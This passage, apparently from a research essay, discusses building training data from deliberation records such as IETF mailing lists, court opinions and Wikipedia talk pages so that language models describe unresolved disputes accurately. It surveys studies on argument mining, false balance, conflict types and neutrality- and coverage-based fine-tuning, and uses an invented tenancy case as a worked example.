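Two other projects work with the text of the archive. *LEDA* (Karan, 2023) introduced a collection of IETF emails labelled by dialogue act, meaning what the writer is doing at each point in a decision, and tested a preliminary model that assigns the labels. TextFlow, a search method presented at a workshop during an IETF meeting in 2025, looks for the comments about a given change to a draft, or for the change related to a given comment. In one example, a default value in a draft changed from 3 to 1. Finding the email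 behind such a change could show a model which objections a group accommodated.

Few researchers have studied these archives as training data. Neither project trained a model to describe a dispute, and nobody appears to have published work that uses the IETF's archive for that purpose.

### Summarising the IETF's work with language models

Several people have used existing models to summarise what working groups do. Jiménez (2024), in *Automating IETF Insights generation with AI*, had models write reports from minutes, attendance lists, drafts and agendas. Each report covers the main companies present, the number of attendees, the topics and the main decisions, but has no set place for unresolved objections. Jiménez did not formally evaluate the reports, but found that the larger models, such as GPT-4o, invented very little. However, the sample report has chapters on a "Next Generation Internet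 Protocol" group and a "Working Group on Advanced Networking", and neither seems to be a real IETF group. Jiménez also says that the system cannot connect a draft with the discussion of it, so a reader could not tell whether an objection had changed anything.

In Educated Guesswork's *I automatically generated minutes for five years of IETF meetings*, the engineer Eric Rescorla describes using models to turn automatic transcripts into minutes. He prompted the model for discussion points, decisions and next steps, but not for open objections, and reminded it that the IETF does not judge consensus in meetings. Even so, the minutes sometimes recorded consensus where there was none and attributed remarks to the wrong people. Rescorla did not count these errors, but both kinds are serious in an account of who disagreed.

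Nottingham's talk *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, given at the IETF's 2026 meeting in Vienna, presented two tools designed to focus more on unresolved questions. One, *ietf-llm*, gathers a working group's drafts, emails, minutes and transcripts so that a model can search them and report what is open and what the group recently decided. The other is a set of written instructions for models. It includes the rule "Feeling resolved ≠ resolved", meaning that agreement among the most vocal people decides nothing until a chair declares it, and a reminder that a group can reopen a question after the chair has declared consensus. These are sensible rules for reporting whether a question is settled, but Nottingham gave no results on how well models follow them. The older models that were given Wikipedia's neutrality rules did not apply them reliably.

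Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) is closer to the kind of summary a model should learn to write. It covers a dispute over the terms websites could use to express preferences about AI training and text mining. The summary separates the points on which the working group was converging from those still unresolved, and describes how an argument over a broad category for AI use affected the draft. It is unofficial, so a developer would need to check it against the archive before using it as an example answer.

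### What the archives leave out

Many participants work for companies with a stake in the result, and the custom of speaking only for oneself can obscure this. Nottingham instructs models not to attribute positions to companies or treat an email address as proof of affiliation. That is fair to engineers who disagree with their employers, but a reader of the cookie dispute needs to know that Merriman worked for an advertising company. A developer could keep affiliations that people state themselves while attributing each argument to the person who made it.

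Silence is hard to interpret. People who said nothing about the privacy rules in 1998 may have accepted them, grown tired of the subject or expected browser makers to ignore them. Earlier drafts had also met with silence until a last call drew a burst of objections. BTW Media's *Mailing list consensus after the mailing list declines* reports that 4,457 people posted more than 138,000 messages to IETF lists in 2025, and notes that an archive cannot show whether anyone paid attention to a message.

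Some of the cookie debate also happened out of public view. Kristol's subgroup worked partly through conference calls and a private mailing list, and Alvestrand answered Grand on an IESG list that had no public archive. The advertising networks missed the early discussions because they did not know that the IETF was writing a cookie standard, so their absence from those threads is not evidence that they agreed.

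Many other standards bodies restrict their debates to members, as ISO mostly does, so a collection of open archives would contain a lot about internet engineering and much less about topics such as the safety of toys or medical devices.

Newer messages may also make disagreements look milder than they are, because some are drafted with AI. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) describes how Feng, who is not a native English speaker, uses AI to draft emails to IETF lists. The drafts tend to hedge between positions even when Feng has chosen one. Feng revises them before sending, but other people may not. This is one person's experience, and nobody seems to have measured how common the effect is. Threads from the 1990s, like the one about cookies, do not have this problem.

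## Turning a record into a training example

A developer can turn court opinions, peer reviews and mailing-list threads into training examples in much the same way. The developer first specifies the question and the date, extracts the positions and reasons, and links each position to its speaker and evidence. The developer then records the concessions, the unanswered objections and how the discussion closed, gives each position a weight, and writes the answer the model should learn to give. This sequence is a proposal, but researchers have tested something close to several of the steps, mostly on other kinds of text.

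### An invented case

The following case is invented, including its court, judges and survey. A state's law requires landlords to give "written notice" thirty days before ending a tenancy. A landlord, Harlow Homes, sends its notice to a tenant, Elena Ruiz, as a text message. She reads it the same day but argues in court that a text is not written notice. In March 2024 the state's supreme court rules for the landlord, five to two.

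| Position | Judges | Reasons and evidence | Concessions and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text is written notice, even if the tenant never reads it | Adeyemi, joined by three others | "Written" ordinarily covers any words a person can read and keep. Phone records show when a message arrived. | Adeyemi concedes that the rule could be hard on a tenant who misses the message. |
| A text is written notice if the tenant admits reading it | Brandt, alone | Notice has done its job once the tenant knows. | Nobody replies to Brandt. |
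| A text is not written notice | Castellano, joined by Dunn | Tenants miss messages. In a survey of 400 legal aid clients, 11% had changed their phone number within a year. Also, a 2015 law allows notice by email only if the tenant has agreed in writing, which would be pointless if any electronic message already counted. | Castellano concedes that Ruiz read the text. Adeyemi replies that legal aid clients may not be typical tenants, but does not answer the point about email. |

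The opinions bear on at least two questions a tenant might ask: whether a text message is valid notice in this state, and whether it should be. The first has an answer, but the second is a live disagreement, so each training example needs to specify which question it is about. Each example also needs a date, because a later law or ruling could reverse the answer, as happened to the rule in *Betts v. Brady*. Suppose the developer checks for such a change on December 1, 2026 and finds none.

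A yes-or-no label would hide Brandt's position, since Brandt voted with the majority but rejected its general rule. If the example recorded only that 11% of tenants change their number each year, the model would learn a claim about all tenants that the survey of legal aid clients can't support. Linking each entry to the passage it came from lets a second person catch such mistakes.

Concessions narrow the dispute. Both sides accept that Ruiz read the message, so they disagree mainly about tenants who don't read theirs. Unanswered objections are harder to mark, because someone has to read the whole record to confirm that nobody replied. Even then, the label should record only that the published opinions contain no reply, because Adeyemi may have had a good answer to the point about email or may have thought it too weak to discuss.

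The entry for closure should include the result and its effect. Five of the seven judges ruled for Harlow Homes, but only four adopted the general rule. Four is a majority, so the rule binds the state's lower courts. Castellano and Dunn still disagree with it.

### Setting the weight

The easiest way to weight the positions is by the number of judges who held each one. This gives 71% to the ruling for the company and 29% to the dissent, or 57%, 14% and 29% if Brandt's position counts separately. These figures accurately describe the court, but they are not the chance that a text is valid notice in this state, which is close to 100% because the lower courts have to follow the ruling. They are also a poor estimate of opinion among lawyers in general.

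Another option is to give more weight to people with expertise in the relevant part of the question. The judges are experts on how to read a statute, but they have no special knowledge of how often tenants miss text messages, while a housing researcher might. Expertise is also hard to establish in records where people use pseudonyms.

A developer could instead weigh the evidence. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose between documents that contradict each other on a fact. A language model scored each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The researchers then checked the choices against human judgments in 200 cases.

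| How the system chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% |
| Equal weight for all five criteria | 71.2% |
| Weights fixed in advance | 75.6% |
| The language model picked a document directly | 78.3% |
| Weights derived from the scores | 82.7% |

The last method gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ. Write $q_{dc}$ for document $d$'s share of the total score on criterion $c$. With $m$ documents, $S_c$ measures how well the criterion separates them, from 0 if they all score the same to 1 if a single document has the whole score. The weight $w_c$ is the criterion's share of the total separation:

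$$S_c=1+\sum_{d}q_{dc}\log_m q_{dc},\qquad w_c=\frac{S_c}{\sum_k S_k}.$$

Suppose authority and recency are the only criteria, and two documents score 0.9 and 0.3 on authority and 0.6 and 0.5 on recency. Authority then gets about 97% of the weight, because it separates the documents far more than recency does.

This worked fairly well in the test, but a criterion that separates documents may not show which ones are right. Wang and colleagues also warn that scoring documents for consistency can favour an incorrect majority. Dropping that criterion reduced accuracy by only 2.1%, so a developer who worries about unpopular but correct positions could probably leave it out. However, the method picks a single winner rather than dividing attention between positions. For conflicts of opinion, the system presents every viewpoint with its source, without weighting them.

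The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told author teams to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. A team can combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, but there is no formula for this, and two teams could reach different levels from the same ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team gives only the two ratings. If the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, it can state the finding as a fact.

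Separate ratings for evidence and agreement suit live disagreements. With a single rating, a question that experts have studied heavily and still dispute might get the same medium confidence as one on which they agree but have little evidence. The minimum wage dispute seems to be the first kind. In the invented case, the evidence on how often tenants miss messages is limited and agreement is low, so a good answer would mention the survey and the objection to it without putting a probability on either side.

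A developer who uses the scale still has to decide whose agreement counts, and evidence cannot settle whether protecting a tenant matters more than a landlord's convenience. The IPCC also designed the scale for teams assessing a large scientific literature, and few talk pages resemble one.

Two practices in the guidance would transfer more easily. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Annotators who assign weights could do the same, and the developer could keep their first figures. Author teams must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each finding. Storing a similar account with each training example would let someone else dispute the weight.

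### Three answers to one question

Suppose a tenant in the invented state asks whether a landlord can end a tenancy by text message. A flattened answer might read:

> Yes. Written notice means any message that you can read and keep, so a text message counts.

This is correct about the law, but it presents the majority's reasoning as if nobody had disputed it. A falsely balanced answer makes a worse mistake:

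> Judges disagree about this. Some think a text message counts as written notice because you can read and keep it. Others think tenants need more protection because texts are easy to miss. Both sides make good points, and the question remains open.

Each sentence about the judges is accurate, yet a tenant who believed the answer might ignore a valid notice and lose their home. A good answer would be closer to this:

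> Yes, as of December 2026, a text message is written notice even if the tenant doesn't read it. The state supreme court ruled this in *Ruiz v. Harlow Homes* (2024), so you should treat the thirty days as running. Five of the seven judges sided with the landlord, but one of them would have counted a text only when the tenant admits reading it. The two dissenters noted that a 2015 law allows notice by email only if the tenant has agreed in writing, a condition that would make little sense if any electronic message already counted. The majority did not answer that point. A new law or a later ruling could change the rule.

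Someone with thirty days to move may want only the first two sentences, and a model should be able to stop there. A developer who wrote only the long version might teach the model to recite a dissent to everyone who asks about the law. The same record can also supply examples with different answers. If a tenant asks whether texts *should* count, the answer should treat the court's ruling as background and give most of its space to the reasons on each side.

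### False balance in the news

In the classic study of false balance, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined how leading American newspapers had covered climate change up to 2002. They found that the reporting was out of step with the scientific consensus on the human contribution to warming, and they attributed this to journalists' norm of giving both sides. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) explain in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* that the norm appealed partly because a reporter on deadline who couldn't assess a complicated claim could quote both sides instead. An annotator with an hour to read a long thread may also be tempted to present both sides rather than assess them.

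McAllister and colleagues then examined newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397, or 90%, represented the science accurately. Another 150, about 6%, were falsely balanced, and 113 denied climate change or played down the human role. Accuracy seemed to improve over time, though several historically conservative papers were less accurate. The sample included letters and editorials, whose writers may not aim for balance.

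They also review less reassuring work. Wetts found in 2020 that press releases opposing action on climate change received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. Brüggemann and Engesser found in 2017 that journalists had moved toward quoting contrarians in order to dismiss them. That practice would be a reasonable model for answering a settled question that has vocal dissenters.

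People still cite the 2004 study, often as evidence about current reporting. A model trained on those citations could easily repeat a finding about the 1990s as if it described newspapers today, which is another reason to attach dates to claims.

The coders defined balance as roughly equal attention and emphasis, not necessarily equal space, so a developer can't detect false balance just by counting words. The falsely balanced answer to the tenant would still mislead if it gave the majority three sentences and the dissent one, because it would still call the question open.

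### When to choose and when to report both sides

The right response to a conflict depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions, searched the web for each, and had trained annotators sort the results into five types.

| Type | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly |
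| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, since it depends on the city, and don't present them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Choose the most recent answer |
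| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Choose the reliable answer and ignore the false one |

Small changes to the invented case would change its type. If legislators had banned notice by text in 2025, the court's ruling would be outdated, and the model should give the new rule. If a neighbouring state's court had ruled the other way, the two rulings would be complementary, since each is correct in its own state. As the case stands, a model should choose one side when asked what the law is, and report both sides when asked what it should be.

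The third type is too broad for a developer who cares about the weight of evidence. It covers both clashes of values and disputes over research, and a neutral summary suits clashes of values better. If forty good studies pointed one way and two weak ones the other, a neutral summary could create false balance.

Models in the study had the most trouble with conflicting-opinion questions. Given only the question and the search results, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as expected to 36.2% of them, compared with 74% or more for the other types. It often gave only one view or strongly favored one of several. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model had to name the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when the researchers supplied the correct type. These gains are a good reason to include the type in training examples. Naming the type first slightly reduced performance where there was no conflict,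 from 78.4% to 74.7%, so the training data also needs plenty of questions with undisputed answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, including its own, and its grades matched people's on 89 of 100 responses. Newer models might do better without help. But naming the type was difficult for the 2025 models, the best of which was right 65.3% of the time.

### Automating the extraction

Reading every record by hand would be slow and expensive, so a developer would want a model to do most of the extraction. Researchers call this task argument mining. Its usual stages, according to *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), are to divide a text into segments, label each one as a claim or a premise, find pairs of related segments, and decide whether one segment in each pair supports or attacks the other. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic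 Deliberation* (2026) says the task is notoriously difficult and has no robust solution yet, though language models are making new approaches possible.

Some existing tools cover part of the work. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes systems that turn meeting transcripts and public comments into maps of issues and arguments. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a model the topic, the speaker's side and one turn of a debate, and has it list up to four distinct claims or reasons. That prompt would help with listing positions, but it would not find unanswered objections, because the model isn't given the other turns.

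In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify whether one argument supports or attacks another in European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human labels on 74% of 481 pairs of arguments, and two human coders agreed with each other on about 77%. Neither figure is high enough to trust a single label.

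The researchers then compared two debates with summaries that models had written. They gave every proposal a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. With combined support $s$ and combined attack $a$, the strength is

$$0.5+0.5(s-a).$$

Each argument starts at 0.2, and $n$ separate supporting arguments combine to $1-0.8^n$. Three supporters and one attacker give a strength of about 0.64, while ten supporters and one attacker give about 0.85. The measure has the same weakness as a head count, since ten shallow arguments outweigh one fatal objection.

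Even so, a summary can distort the balance of a debate by leaving out opposing arguments. One proposal, to continue a programme for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the original debate, which is slight net opposition. In a summary by Claude Haiku, a smaller model, it rose to 0.89 because the summary included only one opposing argument. Sonnet's summary included six, and the strength was 0.54. Across the two debates, between 19% and 53% of proposals stayed on the same side of 0.5. These figures understate the agreement, because many proposals began at almost exactly 0.5 and a tiny change counted as a failure. When a difference of up to 0.1 was allowed, Sonnet's summaries matched the original on 52% of proposals in one debate and 40% in the other, while Haiku's matched on 30% and 0%. Some of the distortion may come from the measurement, because Haiku also built the argument maps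 for this comparison and had labelled only 68% of the test pairs correctly.

The DeliberationBank dataset is a larger test of whether summaries leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, had models summarise them, and recruited 4,500 other people to rate the summaries. The ratings were used to train an automatic judge, which scored summaries written by 18 models.

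To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for a question on tariffs, and about 0.02 for an open question about how AI changes people's lives. They also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

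These differences are small, and the automatic judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48. But the differences point the same way under both definitions of a minority, even though the two groups hardly overlapped. Many people who felt outnumbered had said fairly ordinary things, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. A short summary could reasonably omit that opinion. The dissent in the invented case is different, because it bears directly on the question and one of its arguments has no answer. A developer should therefore check how relevant an omitted view was, as well as how many people held it.

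When a record is missing or stops early, models can simulate the rest, but they may not reach the conclusion the people would have reached. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kind of simulation. Two education experts independently labelled what tutors were doing in 825 messages to students, then discussed their differences until they agreed. For the 336 messages on which the experts had first disagreed, the researchers gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' original labels and had them debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual label 52.1% of the time, and 47.6% of the time when each copy also received a persona based on one expert's doctoral thesis.

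About a tenth of the debates ended without agreement, and the researchers counted those as wrong. Leaving them out raises the figures to roughly 59% and 53%. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss would have been right half the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and the copies never saw what the experts had said to each other, so a current model with more context might do better. Still, a developer shouldn't add a simulated ending to an unfinished dispute and treat it as a record.

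The main experiment in the same study suggests a better use of models. He and his colleagues had six models label thousands of other tutoring messages and picked out those on which the models disagreed most. Each expert then labelled 60 of these and explained their reasons, which took just under three hours. A model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions the experts had refined over six months. This was one project with two experts who already knew the material well, but a developer could try the same approach with deliberation records by running several models on each one and sending people the passages where the models' extractions differ.

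The finished example can include the extracted steps or only the answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on which works better in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They trained four models to judge each retrieved document and note its key fact, name the type of conflict, and then answer or decline to answer. They also trained versions of two of the models on the answers alone. When the prompt was short and didn't describe the procedure, the versions trained on the steps did better on every measure.

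Training helped most with recognising when the documents could not support an answer. It helped less with matching the response to the type of conflict, which is the measure closest to reporting a dispute honestly. With the short prompt, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on that measure rose from 0.743 before training to 0.795 after. The automatic judges also agreed only moderately with people on that measure. Mishra and colleagues have not yet compared their method with training on the same labels out of sequence, so the order of the steps may not matter. The documents were web pages, not deliberation records, but the result supports keeping the steps in the training example.

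### Permission to use the text

Some archives that anyone can read restrict reuse. Opinions of the American federal courts are in the public domain, and ICLR's reviews carry a licence that allows reuse with credit. Wikipedia's licence, which also covers talk pages, requires credit, and anyone who shares an adaptation must use the same terms. Whether a trained model counts as an adaptation is legally disputed. People who post to IETF mailing lists keep the copyright in their messages, so a developer should get legal advice before publishing a dataset of them. A sensible minimum is to follow Mishra and colleagues, who store the source of every document in their dataset and tell users to check the original licences before redistributing anything.

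A licence also doesn't establish what contributors expected. The people recruited for DeliberationBank gave informed consent. He's team used tutoring transcripts from companies whose user agreements covered the sharing, and removed identifying details before anyone labelled the transcripts. Someone who argued on a talk page in 2008 knew that strangers could read the comment, but could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it.

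Linking each position to its speaker makes this harder. A judge acts in public and should appear by name. In the invented case, "the tenant" would work as well as Ruiz's name. For a Wikipedia editor or an anonymous reviewer, the model usually needs to know the person's role and whether two messages came from the same person, but not the name. The developer can replace names with labels such as "editor A" in the training text and keep the credit that a licence requires in a separate file. This protects people only partly, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence and find the original page. Paraphrasing makes that harder but may distort the position. Wikipedia lets departing editors have their accounts renamed, but a dataset made before the change would still contain the old name.

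People may also become less candid if they know that their arguments will train a model. A reviewer might soften a criticism, or an engineer might move a frank objection from a public list to a private call. Later records would then show less disagreement than there was. None of the studies above measured this effect, so its size is unclear. Waiting several years before using a record might reduce it, since the dispute would matter less to the people involved by then.

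A developer could also let contributors opt out, which respects their wishes but can bias the data. If Castellano and Dunn withdrew their dissent, the invented record would show only the five judges on the other side. The developer should at least mark where someone has withdrawn a contribution, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the gap as agreement.

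## Training the model

Once the examples are ready, a developer has to decide how to train the model on them. The model's earlier training may have included similar material, because large public collections of training text contain some deliberation records.

### Records in existing training text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of eight terabytes of openly licensed text, mostly in English, for pretraining language models. It includes Wikipedia's talk pages as well as its articles. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) is a German collection that lists Wikipedia's discussions as a separate source. The Common Pile figures in the table are for the mix of about a trillion tokens on which Kandpal and colleagues trained a model.

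| Collection | Records | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Wikipedia and related sites, articles and talk pages together | 86.1 billion | 8.6% |
| Common Pile | Discussions of software on GitHub | 60.6 billion | 6.1% |
| Common Pile | American court decisions | 19.4 billion | 1.9% |
| Common Pile | British parliamentary debates | 14.4 billion | 1.4% |
| German Commons | Wikipedia discussions | 1.2 billion | 0.8% |
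| German Commons | Court decisions | 2.8 billion | 1.8% |
| German Commons | Parliamentary debates | 1.0 billion | 0.7% |

Kandpal and colleagues don't count the talk pages separately, but the German figures give some idea of their size. German Wikipedia's discussions contain about 41% as many tokens as its articles.

Neither collection lists peer reviews or standards bodies' mailing lists as a source. The closest source in the Common Pile is a set of 655 proposals for changes to the Python programming language, which include the reasons for each change but make up only 0.002% of the mix. Companies that train on general web pages may well have collected OpenReview and the IETF's archive, but outsiders usually can't check.

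Some of the records have lost information. The Common Pile keeps only the latest version of each wiki page, so a model gets an argument without the article text that the editors were arguing about. The GitHub discussions are more complete, since each thread is one document containing the comments as people first posted them.

The developers' choices also affect how much the model learns from each source. The court decisions in the Common Pile originally took up more space than the wikis, but Kandpal and colleagues repeated the wikis, GitHub threads and parliamentary debates six times and used the court decisions once. They ended training with a short phase on text they considered high quality, which included the wikis but none of the other three sources.

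The German court decisions contain few dissents because only the Constitutional Court publishes them. The two collections of its decisions total about 60 million tokens.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law*, an older and more specialised collection with far more legal argument. It contains about 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal text, including some 10 billion words of court opinions, 7 billion words of court filings and 1 billion words of congressional hearings. They added the filings because judges' opinions tend to be less argumentative than lawyers' briefs. They don't report how many of the opinions are dissents.

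Henderson and colleagues also warn against filtering legal text with a simple list of offensive words, since judges often quote such words as evidence. Kandpal and colleagues filtered court decisions for toxic language, but all their filters together removed less than 3% of the court documents, so they probably lost few dissents this way.

### Why exposure may not show in answers

A pretrained model given the first ten messages of a talk page may write a convincing eleventh. But a user's question looks more like the start of a reference page, where a single answer usually follows, and later stages of training can strengthen the model's habit of giving only one answer.

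Models can often produce more positions than they give by default. When PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered questions about disputed topics, an automatic judge rated 43% of its answers neutral. Adding instructions to the same questions raised the share to 80%. In another study, telling a small model to give several perspectives raised its coverage score from 16.6 to 27.2. These results suggest that adding more deliberation records to pretraining, without changing the later stages, could leave a model's usual answers much as they were. They aren't evidence that the models learned the extra positions from such records, because neither study traced where those positions came from.

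### Written answers and soft labels

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on written target answers, like the good answer about text messages and tenancies. For a question $x$ and a target answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the question and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds the target answer likely. Having only one target per question is less of a problem here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the target itself describes several positions.

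The loss counts every token equally, which is a weakness. Crediting the dissenters' argument to the majority would make the account of the tenancy case false but change only a few words, so a model could make this kind of mistake and still have a low average loss.

A developer could instead fine-tune the model on the records themselves, without writing any answers. This would take less work, but it would mostly teach the model to write the next message in an argument.

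When people have voted, the developer can use soft labels. Let $p_k$ be the share of people who chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives it. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k,$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. In the invented tenancy case, the judges voted five to two for the landlord. A model that gives the landlord a probability of 5/7 has a loss of about 0.60, while one that gives 99% has a loss of about 1.32. If the label recorded only the winner, the second model would do better, with a loss of 0.01 compared with 0.34.

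Researchers have tried training models on soft labels derived from judges' votes, mainly to improve calibration. But a model can learn the right probabilities without describing the disagreement to users. If it samples its answer from those probabilities, five users in seven will hear that the landlord should win and the other two will hear the opposite. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a vote distribution also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

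### Modelling individual judges

Gordon and colleagues wanted to know who disagreed, so they trained a model to predict whether each annotator would label a comment toxic or acceptable. The method resembles a film recommendation system, except that it has to predict reactions to comments that nobody in the data has rated.

The user then chooses a jury, for instance six women and six men with a given mix of ethnic backgrounds. The system draws matching annotators from the data, predicts each one's rating, and repeats the draw several times to reach a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

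Predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. Juries chosen by 18 moderators of online communities changed 14% of the system's decisions. These juries included 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset would have supplied.

This is an early classifier and does not write accounts of disputes. Its main lesson for deliberation records is to keep each vote attached to the person who cast it. The method would be easier to apply to a judge with hundreds of recorded votes than to a Wikipedia editor who commented once. It would still predict only positions, without the arguments for them, and the attempt to predict Supreme Court dissents from profiles of the justices shows how hard predicting positions alone can be. Choosing a jury is also the wrong way to report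 a real dispute, because the account should describe the people who took part.

### The neutral-point-of-view study

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. A developer can therefore reward a property of the whole answer, such as neutrality, without specifying its wording. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues rewarded neutrality this way with only 300 examples in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

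Four expert writers wrote answers to questions on 89 disputed topics, such as whether to lower the American drinking age. They followed an adapted version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, gathered sources and criticised one another's drafts. Some asked friends or relatives with opposing views to explain those views. First drafts of three neutral answers took one to two hours, and every writer reported distress or a loss of motivation at some point. They also wrote one-sided answers so that the model could learn from bad examples. They found these quicker to write and even "cathartic".

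Three to five annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5. An answer that mentioned only the movement to lower the drinking age scored 2, despite its calm tone. One that gave each side's main argument, including the effect of alcohol on young people's brains, scored 4.33. In all, 172 answers averaged at least 3 and so counted as neutral, and 132 of these fell in the top group.

The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2 on the 132 best answers, trained a reward model on all 300, and then used its scores for reinforcement learning. They trained only a few million added weights and left the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they also trained versions in which every weight could change.

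They tested each version on 1,190 new questions, some about the original topics and some about 30 others. Gemini 1.5 judged whether the answers were neutral, gave supporting details and oversimplified the dispute. Its neutrality labels had matched the annotators' on 95% of the 300 written answers. These are the results for the 30 new topics:

| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Oversimplifies |
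|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 54.7% | 27.0% |
| With instructions | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Instructions and reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning | 84.3% | 49.3% | 19.0% |
| Instructions and fine-tuning of all weights | 92.3% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Instructions and fine-tuning of added weights | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Instructions, fine-tuning of added weights, then reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

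Instructions alone made the answers more neutral but less detailed. Fine-tuning produced most of the remaining gain in neutrality, while reinforcement learning mainly added detail. The gap between 97.7% and 99.3% means little because the judge's ratings differ from people's on one answer in twenty. Reinforcement learning also worked much less well without fine-tuning first, so developers still need the written answers for fine-tuning.

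Training a small set of added weights, rather than every weight, seems to have helped the model generalise. The fully fine-tuned version gave supporting details in 80% of its answers on the original topics but only 54% on new ones. The version with added weights did no worse on new topics than on the original ones.

None of these scores measured whether the details were true. One sample answer from the best method, about drawing electoral districts to favour a party, says that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the practice "is not unconstitutional". The Court actually held, by five votes to four, that federal courts could not decide such claims, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote a dissent. The answer leaves out the vote and the dissent, and attributes the arguments to "some people" and "others". A target answer built from the Court's record could have included all of this information.

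The choice of topics also limits the study. Hoffmann and colleagues left out questions with a scientific consensus, so the model had no examples of when to give one answer. They also chose not to rank scientific evidence above widespread moral views, which is reasonable for a dispute about values but could produce false balance in a dispute about facts. They leave open how to find the perspectives an answer should include, and deliberation records might help most with this.

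### Rewarding coverage with OP-GRPO

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model directly for covering a list of positions. Their method, OP-GRPO, is partly named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

The model first learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. It then writes several answers to each question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that group and less likely if it is below. The reward for an answer is

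$$R=1.5\,C+0.3\,U+F.$$

Here $C$ is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and $U$ is the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct. $F$ adds up to 0.2 for following the format. $C$ counts most because its weight is 1.5, while the weight of $U$ is 0.3. Suppose there are six reference perspectives and the model lists five distinct ones, three of which match. If the answer follows the format, its reward is 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.25. In training, Fu and colleagues awarded the first two parts in steps, so the actual rewards would differ slightly.

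A separate program matches perspectives by comparing their meanings. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest match, and each can count only once. Without this rule, the Qwen2.5-3B model's score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

The main test used 2,000 questions with at least five reference perspectives each. Another program estimated how well the model's answer supported each perspective, on a scale up to 100. The trained models were not told to give several views.

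| Model | No training or instruction | Told to give several views | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |

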